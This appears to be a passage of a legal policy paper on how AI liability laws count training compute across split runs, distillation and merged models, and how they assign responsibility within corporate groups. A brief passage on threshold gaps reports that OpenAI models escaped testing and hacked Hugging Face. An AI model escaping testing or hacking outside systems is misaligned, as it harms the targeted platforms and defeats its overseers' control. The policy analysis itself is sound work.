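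$$\text{effective threshold} = \max\left(10^{26},\ \frac{\$100\ \text{million}}{\text{price per operation}}\right)$$

SB 1047 also had a gap for cheap fine-tuning. A fine-tuned copy below the compute limit counted as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under the literal text, a developer could spend $1 million fine-tuning a covered model, and the result would be neither a covered model nor a derivative unless someone combined it with other software. This was probably a drafting mistake, but a defendant facing billions in damages would raise it.

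The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act refers to "a training run using aggregate computational resources". The word "aggregate" should prevent a developer from dividing one run among several data centres and counting each separately. But the phrase refers to a single training run. If S finishes pre-training in March and T starts its own work on different chips in June, a court could easily find two runs. Adding up the compute from "all training runs that contributed to the model" would avoid this.

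European rules cover S and T more easily, partly because the threshold is lower. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. S's model exceeds that threshold by itself. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines count pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data toward the total. A company that modifies another's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's compute. A third of S's total is 2×10^25, so T qualifies as a provider. If several companies develop a model together, the guidelines usually treat the coordinator as the provider, which could well be P. These rules impose regulatory duties but do not make providers compensate victims.

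| Rule | What counts toward the model | Result for S and T |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The original run plus the developer's later training | A frontier model, but probably no frontier developer |
| RAISE Act, 2026 text | The same | Covered if they acted in concert |
| SB 1047 | All training, but with a separate fine-tuning limit for models already covered | Covered only if they acted in concert and their combined cost exceeded $100 million |
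| ARCH Act | Aggregate resources used in "a training run" | Depends on whether their work was one run |
| EU guidelines | Cumulative compute, including synthetic data | Both covered if they release their models in the EU |

A drafter could combine the better parts of these rules. The law would count all earlier training toward the model's compute, whoever did it. It would then add up the compute used by a company, its affiliates and anyone acting in concert with them, and treat the company as a developer if the sum exceeded a minimum such as 3×10^25 operations. This would cover P's subsidiaries, which together used 1.1×10^26 operations, but not the start-up that added 10^22.

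A fixed minimum also seems better than the EU's one-third rule for this purpose. Under the one-third rule, a company could add almost 10^26 operations of training, nearly a full threshold's worth, to a model that took 3×10^26 without becoming a provider. A fixed minimum has to be revised as training becomes more efficient, but so does the threshold.

### Distillation, synthetic data and merged models

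Adding up training runs does not help if the developer transfers a model's abilities to a new model without continuing the original model's training. In distillation, the new model (the "student") usually has its own weights rather than those of the stronger model (the "teacher"). SB 53 and the current RAISE Act count modifications to "a preceding foundation model", and a separate student would be hard to describe as a modification of its teacher.

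Suppose S trains a teacher with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2×10^26 operations. The teacher then writes 1 trillion tokens of training text, and T uses them to train a student with 100 billion parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on one takes about six, so the student's total depends heavily on what the law includes:

| Operations included | Student's total |
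|---|---|
| The student's own training | 6×10^23 |
| Its training and the generation of the teacher's text | 1.6×10^24 |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | About 1.2×10^26 |

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, as the EU guidelines do, more than doubles the student's total but still leaves it at less than 2% of an American threshold. Only a rule that also counts the compute used to train the teacher would classify the student as a frontier model. Without such a rule, victims of a catastrophe caused by the student would have to argue that the real cause was the teacher, which they may never have encountered.

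A 2025 New York State Senate print of the RAISE bill treated any model that a developer made by distilling a frontier model as a frontier model too. The bill applied to "large developers", which had trained at least one frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million and had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. The version that passed later that year counted a distilled model only if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The 2026 text dropped the distillation clause.

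The minimum protected small developers but would also have exempted T's student. At the chip price assumed above, $5 million buys about 3.6×10^24 operations, more than twice what the student needs, even counting the teacher's text. A lower minimum would cover the student, but also more university projects and small businesses.

The definition of distillation was narrow in other ways. It covered a "supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. A student model as large as its teacher would have fallen outside the definition, and a student that copied only the teacher's skill at hacking might have too. A developer that used the teacher to score the student's answers during reinforcement learning could also have argued that the definition did not apply, because this is not ordinarily supervised learning.

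A broader definition would need a limit, because AI-written text is now common on the internet and almost every new model learns from some of it. A rule that counted the teacher's training in all these cases would make nearly every developer a frontier developer. The definition could apply only when a developer deliberately collects a stronger model's outputs to reproduce its abilities. It could apply automatically when the teacher belongs to an affiliate, since S and T could not plausibly claim to have come across each other's outputs by accident.

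Merging models creates a similar problem. Developers can combine the weights of two separately trained models, for instance by averaging them, with very little extra computation. SB 53 and the RAISE Act refer to "the original training run" and "a preceding foundation model" in the singular, but a merged model may have several of each. Adding a phrase such as "each model from which it derives" would remove the ambiguity.

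### Proving how much compute a developer used

In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff has to prove that each element of the claim is more likely true than not. Under a compute-based liability law, victims would therefore have to prove that the model crossed the threshold, using records that the developer holds. They could demand training logs and chip rental invoices once they had sued. Before that, they might not know whether the law applied, because large AI companies usually keep their training compute secret.

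The transparency laws provide little help. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but not the number of operations used to train it. A company that considers itself below the threshold publishes nothing. New York also requires large frontier developers to file a statement listing their main owners, which could help connect S and T to P. The state's enforcement office may ask for other information in the statement, presumably including compute. But only large frontier developers have to file, so S and T would stay out of the register if they claimed not to qualify.

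A liability law could shift the burden of proof. If victims produced some evidence that a model exceeded the threshold, such as its size and the length of the training run, the developer would have to prove that it did not. SB 53 already does something similar for whistleblowers. Once an employee shows that protected disclosures contributed to a dismissal, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Shifting the burden seems fair because the developer can count its own operations far more easily than a victim can. A judge could keep commercially sensitive figures confidential.

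For S and T, the burden should apply to the whole group. Otherwise each could produce accurate records of its own work and claim to know nothing about the other's.

Cloud companies are another source of evidence. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to check customers that used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator would have had to record each customer's identity, business purpose and method of payment, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and keep the records for seven years. California's Attorney General could have asked to see them. The duty would have applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

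The checks would have worked less well against a split run. They applied when "a customer" used sufficient resources, so a cloud company that rented chips to S and T separately might have checked neither. If P owned the cluster, P would have been checking its own subsidiaries. The penalties were also small compared with the rental income, at up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a $10 million limit for related violations.

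SB 53 and the current RAISE Act impose no such checks. A liability law that restored these checks should require cloud companies to ask who controls each customer and whether the work continues another company's training. A training run can be harder to detect when its hardware is dispersed, so the cloud companies' customer records would supplement the developer's own records rather than replace them.

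### Powerful models below the threshold

Aggregation rules are useful only if dangerous models take more than 10^26 operations in total, and many of today's strongest models apparently do not. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took considerably fewer, according to a passage backslashN (2026) quoted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. According to the same discussion, Anthropic clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training.

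No rule for counting training phases can put these models above SB 53's compute threshold, because Anthropic has already counted those phases. Even if S had trained a similar model by itself, in a single run and with perfect records, the model would not have been a frontier model under SB 53.

The threshold may still cover the most powerful models. In the LessWrong discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's statement applies to most but not all of its models, and guessed that the company's strongest, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 operations to train. But he also guessed that training improvements available in 2026 had cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third. If that is right, a developer could now use about 10^26 operations to match a model that took 3×10^26.

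The threshold may already have kept one serious incident outside the law. OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, but Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A lower threshold might not have been enough, however, because SB 53 mainly requires reports of incidents that involve death, bodily injury or catastrophic damage. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, later asked California to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

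Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish said that this could affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. In the running example, S and T would each exceed the lower threshold on their own, and P would need at least eleven companies to keep every share of the work at or below it. T's distilled student, at 1.6×10^24 operations, would still be well under the threshold.

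David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations would impose costs on smaller developers and give well-funded laboratories an advantage. That is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported that Sacks has also criticized a draft federal bill that uses 10^25 and that he says Anthropic wrote. Anthropic's disclosure weakens the comparison with 10^27, since several leading models evidently took less than a tenth of that.

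Sacks is right, however, that a fixed threshold covers more companies over time. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to cope with many models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it would exempt more of the efficient models that Anthropic described, so a single threshold can't exclude small developers and still cover every dangerous model.

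A duty to write safety reports costs a small developer money even if its model is harmless, but strict liability for catastrophes costs it little if the model is very unlikely to cause one. Sacks's objection is therefore weaker against a law that only imposes liability, though it regains much of its force if the law also requires every covered developer to hold capital or buy insurance.

### Spending, revenue and capability

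A legislature could use a developer's total spending, instead of compute, to decide who is liable. That test would be harder to avoid by splitting up the training, and auditors are used to checking spending. The 2025 RAISE text partly took this approach by adding up a developer's compute costs across all its frontier models. A broader test could include the cost of generating synthetic data and running failed experiments, which a count of the final model's compute leaves out.

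But spending isn't a fixed measure either. As chips get cheaper, a developer can train a more powerful model for the same money. Estimating the cost also takes some judgment, and both SB 1047 and the 2025 RAISE text accepted a figure "reasonably assessed" by the company training the model. Within a corporate group, P could lower the apparent cost by renting chips to S and T at a discount. Both texts dealt with this by using average market prices instead of the price the company paid.

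Revenue is the easiest measure to verify, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act already add it up across affiliates. But revenue alone would be a poor guide to danger. Four of the seven start-ups in Trout's 2025 figures were below the acts' $500 million threshold, including xAI, which investors valued at $80 billion. A revenue test also applies too late, because the acts use the previous calendar year's figure and a company may train a dangerous model before it has sold anything. Revenue works better as an additional test that reserves the most expensive duties for companies that can afford them.

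A capability test would measure what legislators care about, such as whether a model can carry out a major cyberattack. Anthropic favours testing a model's final capabilities together with whether it can escape monitoring and how far AI contributes to developing new systems, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Kaplan's data illustrate why measuring pre-training alone is inadequate. Three successive Claude Sonnet models predicted text almost equally well after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index and GPT-4.5 scored 137, even though GPT-4.5 had the better pre-training result.

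These figures also show why an index would be hard to use in court. The results came from different testing configurations, so a developer just above a legal limit could argue that a fairer configuration would have put it below. Developers could not contest a count of operations in the same way.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) combines the two by recommending compute as a first filter to identify models that warrant notification requirements and further tests, and then using those tests to decide what precautions are appropriate. In a liability law, the developer of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations might have to test it, and would face strict liability if the model showed dangerous capabilities. Strict liability could also apply to a model below the threshold if a regulator or a court found that it had the same capabilities. P would then gain little by splitting or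 distilling a model, as long as someone tested the result.

Liability also has an advantage over regulation here, because a court considers the case after the harm has happened. If a model has just caused $20 billion of damage, that is fairly strong evidence of what it can do. The ARCH Act already applies only to catastrophic harm, and a legislature could rely on that condition instead of a compute threshold. Small developers would still be safe from suits over ordinary accidents.

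But strict liability would then apply to some models that nobody could have identified as abnormally dangerous beforehand, which weakens its traditional justification. A requirement to hold capital or insurance also has to apply before any harm occurs, so it still needs a test that a company can use when it begins training.

Legislatures will have to revise whatever test they choose. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update its compute thresholds by regulation every year from 2027. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. New York's first report, with any recommended updates, is due a year later.

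## Defining the developer across a corporate group

Once a law has classified a model as a frontier model, it must still identify the companies responsible for the model. Most of the bills mention a developer's affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controller with it. Mentioning affiliates does not make them liable, because a law may count them only to decide whether the developer is large enough to regulate, leaving the developer to bear every duty alone.

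### Counting affiliates without making them liable

SB 53 and the RAISE Act use affiliates in this limited way, counting their revenue toward the $500 million test for a "large frontier developer". Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also counts affiliates toward a $500 million threshold, according to MeriTalk.

Suppose S trains the whole model itself, so it clearly meets the compute threshold, but has no revenue yet. P has revenue of $100 billion. P's revenue makes S a large frontier developer, so S has to publish a safety framework and follow it. P has no duties, because both acts define the developer as a single company and use its affiliates only to measure its size. If S ignores its framework, the state can fine S but not P.

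This is reasonable in a transparency law because it stops a rich group from presenting its laboratory as a small start-up, and S can write a safety framework without P's money. But if a legislature copied the definition into a liability law and made every "large frontier developer" strictly liable for catastrophic harm, S would owe $20 billion and could pay only $0.5 billion. P would owe the victims nothing, even though its revenue helped bring S under the law.

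The New York State Senate's text also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else is responsible for the harm. S could use this to blame P, but the clause gives victims no new claim against P. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that Illinois, like California and New York, leaves enforcement to its attorney general, so victims will not be able to test the definitions in court.

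### What counts as control

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The definition covers P, S and T, and would still cover them if P put a holding company in between.

Neither act defines control. Federal securities regulations, which define an affiliate in almost the same way, define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, a contract or some other means. A court would probably adopt that definition. It easily covers P, which owns all of S, but it doesn't settle whether an investor with 30% of the votes has control. The uncertainty matters little in a revenue test, since most companies near the frontier either exceed $500 million themselves or have an obvious parent that does. It would matter much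 more if control determined who owed $20 billion.

The US House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (the FRONTIER Act, a 2026 bill) defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or that has one of the matching relationships through such an intermediary. The definition omits the word "directly", so on a literal reading P is not S's affiliate, because P owns S with no company in between. If P put a shell company between them, P would become S's affiliate, but the shell would not, because it would own S directly.

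This could change which rules apply to S. The bill's main duties begin when a developer and its affiliates have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. A higher tier, which brings assessment by licensed outside bodies, starts above $5 billion in revenue and at $10 billion in spending. Suppose S has spent $0.8 billion and P has spent $30 billion on AI elsewhere in the group. S is then in the higher tier if P's figures are included, and in neither tier if they are not.

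A court would probably treat the wording as a mistake, because Congress would have no reason to count a grandparent company and ignore a parent. The July 2026 text shows other signs of haste, such as cross-references that cite definitions by letter when the definitions are numbered. Still, some judges are reluctant to correct a statute's wording, and restoring the word "directly" would have no downside.

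Numerical thresholds remove some of the vagueness. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball, defines a company as controlling another if it has at least 25% of the voting interests, can appoint a majority of the governing body, or otherwise exercises a controlling influence. But the draft adds together the AI spending of a developer and its "affiliates under common control". S and T are under common control, but P controls them, so P could argue that its own spending does not count.

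Ball's test closely resembles one in the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, which determines when a bank's owner comes under federal supervision. The act covers a company that holds 25% of any class of voting shares, controls the election of most directors, or has a controlling influence in the judgment of the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve has published detailed presumptions about what counts as influence. For example, it presumes that an investor with a third of a company's total equity has control, even if many of the shares carry no votes. A jury applying Ball's test to an AI developer would have no such guidance.

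Merger notification law sets a higher bar for control. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must report large acquisitions to the antitrust agencies in advance, so they need a quick way to tell which group each company belongs to. A company controls a corporation if it holds at least 50% of the voting securities or has a contractual right to appoint at least half of the directors. It controls a partnership or similar business if it has a right to half of the profits, or to half of the assets if the business closes. The answer is usually clear because there is no "controlling influence" test, but a parent can avoid being treated as in control by keeping its votes and profits below half.

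### Day-to-day managerial authority

Among the AI bills compared here, only the ARCH Act makes a company liable because it controls a developer. The Future of Life Institute's definition of "frontier AI developer" includes anyone who controls one "through day-to-day managerial authority" over how it develops, trains, evaluates or releases models. It excludes passive investors, lenders and licensors, and individual board members, unless they have that authority.

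If P's engineers run the training and its executives manage the release, P is liable and victims can collect from its $200 billion. If P only appoints S's board, approves an annual budget and takes the profits, it probably isn't liable, because it does not manage S's AI work from day to day, even though it could dismiss everyone who runs S. The same condition applies to sister companies, so T would not become liable just because P owns it too.

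Release decisions are a difficult case. A developer might release a major model only a few times a year, and P could keep the final decision on each release while leaving everything else to S. That may be the project's most important safety decision, but P's lawyers would say that a decision made so rarely is not day-to-day management.

The test also gives P a reason to supervise S less. Suppose P has a central safety team that evaluates every model in the group and can order more tests. Evaluation is one of the activities in the definition, so the team could make P liable for $20 billion. P could reduce that risk by disbanding the team. S, with only $0.5 billion to lose, would have little financial reason to replace it.

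Read literally, the definition may also cover some individuals. The ARCH Act does not define "person", and it excludes individual board members who lack managerial authority, which implies that it includes individuals who have that authority. S's chief executive has it, and so could personally owe $20 billion while P owed nothing. The drafters probably did not intend this.

Another clause of the ARCH Act makes it harder for P to pay S's damages voluntarily. It voids any contract that requires anyone other than a frontier AI developer to cover such a developer's liability. According to the bill's findings, developers use business contracts to pass liability to customers, who have little ability to test the models. But if P is not a developer, the clause also voids P's promise to pay S's damages. It could void an insurance policy too, since an insurer is not a developer. An exception for affiliates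 and insurers would solve this.

| Instrument | Test of control | What follows for the controlling company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Not defined | Its revenue counts toward the developer's size |
| FRONTIER Act | Not defined, but the control must run through an intermediary | Its revenue and AI spending count |
| Ball's draft | 25% of votes, power to appoint a board majority, or controlling influence | Its users and AI spending may count |
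| ARCH Act | Day-to-day managerial authority over AI work | It is liable as a developer |
| Bank Holding Company Act | 25% of any class of voting shares, control over the election of a board majority, or controlling influence | It comes under federal supervision |
| Merger notification rules | 50% of votes, or a contractual right to appoint half the board | It reports for the whole group |

### Parents that are developers themselves

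P might also count as a developer because of its own part in the training, whatever the law says about affiliates. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover a person who "initiated the training" of a frontier model. A parent whose board orders and funds a training run has arguably initiated it. But P would reply that it does not meet the "person has used" test, because S used the chips.

Illinois's SB 3444 omits that test. The Illinois General Assembly's text defines a developer as any person or organization that has trained a frontier model or initiated its training, and the bill does not mention affiliates or control. P would find it harder to deny being a developer, but it might not want to, because the bill shields developers from liability. P could claim the shield if it initiated the training and published the required safety documents, but it would have no shield against a suit over its own negligence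 if it stayed out of the project. A broad definition of "developer" therefore hurts victims in this bill, although it helps them in bills that impose liability.

*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that OpenAI supported SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee in May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

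The ARCH Act's definition begins with a person that "conducted or directed" a large enough training run and develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. This wording may give victims their best argument against P. If P ordered S to train a model of a certain size and kept the rights to the finished weights, P directed the run and controls the model, even if it never managed the daily work. P could claim to be a passive investor, but such orders would undercut that claim, so a well-advised parent would try to leave no record of them.

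Ball's draft defines a developer as someone who determines the objectives of training and performs or directs the training or the release. This definition deals better with a parent that intervenes rarely but makes the biggest decisions. If P decides what the model is for and whether to release it, P is a developer. A parent that leaves both decisions to S would still fall outside the definition.

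Under the draft, courts in ordinary injury suits would also consider who had "material control" of the AI system. Material control requires both the technical ability and the legal authority to change how the system operates in the setting where it caused harm. P might have the authority because it owns S, but lack the engineers to make the change. Ball treats material control only as a factor, with no presumption for or against liability.

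### Joint ventures and consortiums

Suppose P and another large company, Q, each own half of a laboratory, J, and each appoint two of its four directors. Each can block a decision but cannot make one alone. SB 53 does not define "control", so each could argue that it has only a veto and therefore does not control J. A court might find that they control J jointly, but the statute does not require that result.

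A numerical test works better here. P and Q each hold 50% of the votes in J, which exceeds the 25% threshold in Ball's draft and just meets the 50% threshold in the merger rules, so both control J under either test. If the merger rules required "more than 50%", neither would control J under them. Under the ARCH Act, the result depends on who manages the AI work. If Q lends J its research managers and P only contributes money, Q could be liable and P would not be.

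The partners can avoid either threshold by adding owners. Three equal owners would each hold a third of the votes, which is below the merger rules' limit. Five would each hold 20%, which is also below Ball's 25%. Only a test of actual influence could then cover any of the owners, even though together they own the whole laboratory.

### Investors that supply compute

Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic and major suppliers of its compute. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google owned 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. None of these shares carry votes. Amazon also holds convertible notes that could raise its stake to 23.6%, but a cap currently prevents full conversion.

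Neither Amazon nor Google meets a test based on votes. The argument that they have a controlling influence would rest on how much business they do with Anthropic. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud providers may prioritize their own computing needs or those of Anthropic's competitors.

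A supplier that could delay Anthropic's next training run has bargaining power, which is different from deciding what Anthropic trains or releases. Google sells the competing Gemini models and has good reasons to want some of Anthropic's projects to fail. If dependence on a supplier were enough to show control, a chip manufacturer or an electricity company might control much of the industry.

The ARCH Act exempts cloud providers that do not "direct or materially shape" the design, training, evaluation or release of a model. The exemption doesn't seem to cover a provider that helps rewrite a developer's training software for its own chips. But only a frontier AI developer in the model's chain of development can be liable under the act, so a provider that loses the exemption still isn't liable unless it also meets the definition of a developer.

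Excluding these investors would not leave victims short in a $20 billion catastrophe, because Anthropic could now pay by itself. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the company's cash at $131 billion, far more than in the 2025 solvency figures. Anthropic also had about $800 billion in compute commitments, so other creditors would have large claims on that money. Victims of a small laboratory with the same kind of investors would be much worse off.

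### Nonprofit parents

A nonprofit can control a company by appointing its directors. Suppose a charity, N, owns 30% of S's shares and can appoint its whole board. Ball's draft and the merger rules would both treat N as S's controller, as would a court that understood control as the power to direct management. The search for a parent usually stops at N, because a nonprofit has no shareholders. If N's board chooses its own successors, nobody controls N, even if a single donor provided most of its money.

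Many people would want N to review S's safety tests and block a dangerous release, since that is the main reason to put a nonprofit in charge. Unfortunately, under the ARCH Act such reviews might amount to managerial authority over evaluation and release, which would make N liable.

Making N liable may not help victims much. If S loses a $20 billion lawsuit and N has a separate endowment of $2 billion, the endowment could pay for a tenth of the harm. If N's only asset is its stake in S, that stake will be close to worthless after the lawsuit. A legislature could therefore exempt a nonprofit's safety oversight from the managerial test without giving up much compensation, but the legislature would have to stop P from creating a charity just to hold P's voting rights.

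### Anthropic's trust and founders' company

Anthropic divides control between two bodies, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board through its Class T stock. The Founder LLC, which belongs to the seven co-founders, holds a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither class has any economic rights, such as a right to a share of the profits.

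Who controls Anthropic depends on the test. Under Ball's draft, the trust controls it because it appoints most of the directors, and the Founder LLC also controls it because it has more than 25% of the votes. Both also control it under the bank test, because each holds all of a class of voting shares. The merger rules weight votes by the share of the board they elect. If the trust elected four of seven directors, it would have 57% of the weighted vote. The Founder LLC would have 50.1% of the vote for the other three seats, or 21% of the weighted vote, so the trust alone would control Anthropic.

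Under the ARCH Act, voting power alone does not give the trust or the Founder LLC control of Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, are more exposed to liability because they run the company and the definition appears to cover individuals. Each co-founder has about 240 million ordinary shares (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Each stake is worth almost $20 billion at the $83 offering price, but a catastrophe caused by Anthropic's model would probably destroy much of that value.

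Holding the trust liable would do more harm than good. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that it is a purpose trust, which trustees manage to achieve a goal rather than to benefit particular people. Its Anthropic share pays nothing, so the trust gets no income from it to pay damages. Liability would also make it harder to recruit trustees like Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, because few people would accept the job if it might bankrupt them.

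Control of Anthropic can also change over time. If a majority of the co-founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company after enough founders leave, but notes that until then the founders and employees together can overrule it.

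A model trained while the founders had control might therefore cause harm years later, when the trust has control. SB 53 and the RAISE Act specify which year's revenue counts but not when control is determined. A liability law should specify a period, and a sensible one would run from the start of training until the harm. Otherwise a parent could argue that it had given up control before the harm, and the new owner could argue that it had no control during training.

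The table shows whether each test treats the holder as a controller.

| Holder | Undefined control, as in SB 53 | ARCH Act | Ball's draft | Merger rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off parent with all the shares | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Partner in a 50/50 joint venture | Unclear | Only if it manages AI work | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon or Google in Anthropic | Probably not | No | Only through a controlling influence | No |
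| Nonprofit that appoints the whole board | Yes | Only if it manages AI work | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's trust | Probably | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's Founder LLC | Probably | No, but founders who manage AI work may be | Yes | Probably not |

### Excluding investors without excluding P

If a size test wrongly counts an investor as an affiliate, the developer may have to publish a safety report that it could otherwise have skipped. The same mistake in a liability test could cost the investor $19.5 billion. Drafters should therefore avoid using one definition of "affiliate" for both tests, although borrowing the definition from a transparency law would be easy.

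Suppose an investor pays $150 million for 30% of an independent start-up that has S's balance sheet and a 1% yearly chance of causing a $20 billion catastrophe. If the law treated the investor as a controller and made it liable for everything the start-up could not pay, its expected liability would be $195 million a year, more than it invested. Few investors would accept this for 30% of the profits. Independent laboratories would struggle to raise money, and the large technology companies, which can fund their own research, would face less competition.

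Someone has to bear that $195 million, and under the present rules the victims do. But a 30% investor may not be able to make the start-up safer, whereas P can replace S's managers at any time. The case for exempting passive minority investors is therefore much stronger than the case for exempting a passive sole owner.

The ARCH Act protects both, and its protection of P goes too far. Akey and Appel found that factories polluted more once their parents were better protected. That also counts against such a narrow test, because it suggests that parents respond to a rule based on their power over a subsidiary.

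A better definition would include any company that holds at least half of a developer's votes, can appoint at least half of its board, or is entitled to at least half of its profits, whether or not the company manages anything. Without the profit test, P could escape the definition by keeping 10% of the votes and 90% of the profits. Below those thresholds, an investor or cloud provider would count only if it actually decided what to train or whether to release it.

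This would cover P and both partners in J, and exclude Amazon and Google on the present facts. It would also cover Anthropic's trust, so it would need an exemption for trustees who have no financial interest. A consortium of three equal owners would still escape unless one of them made the main decisions. Lowering the ownership threshold to 25% would cover all three, but also many ordinary investors in start-ups. A regulator could deal with such cases by publishing presumptions, as the Federal Reserve does for banks.

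### New York's ownership disclosures

Victims also need to find out who controls a developer. From January 2027, the RAISE Act will bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they have a current disclosure statement on file with the state. They must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if they transfer ownership of the model or the information in the statement changes materially.

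If the developer or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the group) is privately held, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of the developer. A beneficial owner is a person or company that has the benefits or powers of ownership, even if the shares are in another name. The statement must also list anyone who had such a stake in the previous five years, which could help victims identify a parent that sold its shares before a catastrophe. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list includes only owners of 50% or more.

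Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that SB 53 has no such program. In New York, a developer that fails to file or files false information faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 a year, which P could easily pay to keep its name off a statement that might connect it to $20 billion in damages. The state can also seek the act's larger civil penalties when a developer fails to submit a required document.

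The rule works well for P and S, because P owns all of S and must be listed under either percentage. The text is less clear about a joint venture owned 51% by a public company and 49% by another company. Both rules seem to apply, the 5% rule because the venture is privately held and the 50% rule because its ultimate parent is publicly traded. If the developer can choose the 50% rule, it does not have to list the 49% owner.

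Anthropic's statement could be nearly empty. The company went public before the law takes effect, so it can use the 50% rule, and neither Amazon nor Google holds close to 50%. The Founder LLC must appear only if its 50.1% of the votes, which carries no right to profits, counts as a 50% "interest". The trust would probably not appear, even though it appoints most of the directors. Anthropic's securities filings describe both bodies in detail. A private developer with a similar structure might have no such filings, and a list of its 5% owners could leave out whoever chose its board.

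The act lets the state decide the form of the statement and require other information. New York could ask each developer to name who can appoint or remove most of its directors, who can order or stop a training run, and who can block a release. It could also ask for a chart of the whole corporate group that lists each company's assets, which would show before any accident that S had $0.5 billion and P had $200 billion.

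## Piercing the corporate veil under existing law

If a statute makes only S liable, victims who know that P owns S and has $200 billion can recover from P only through veil piercing, a doctrine that judges have developed case by case and that most state corporation statutes do not address. If S did all the training itself, the victims must first prove that S owes the $20 billion, and then persuade a court to disregard the legal separation between S and P.

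### The two-part test

California lawyers call the doctrine "alter ego". Justice DiBiaso set out its two conditions in *Sonora Diamond Corp. v. Superior Court* (2000). The parent and subsidiary must share such a unity of interest and ownership that they are not really separate. It must also be inequitable to treat the acts in question as the subsidiary's alone.

New York's test is similar. The owner must have completely dominated the company in the transaction at issue and used that domination to commit a fraud or wrong that injured the plaintiff. The state's highest court applied this test in *Cortlandt Street Recovery Corp. v. Bonderman* (2025). Investors had lost over $1 billion in the collapse of a Greek telecom company, according to Bloomberg Law's *TPG Avoids Billion-Dollar Claim Over Defunct Greek Telecom Firm* (2025), and accused the private equity firm TPG of draining the company's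 money. The court found too little evidence of either domination or a wrong. In a separate opinion, Chief Judge Wilson pointed out that the offering document had told investors exactly where their money would go, a warning that victims of an AI catastrophe would not have had.

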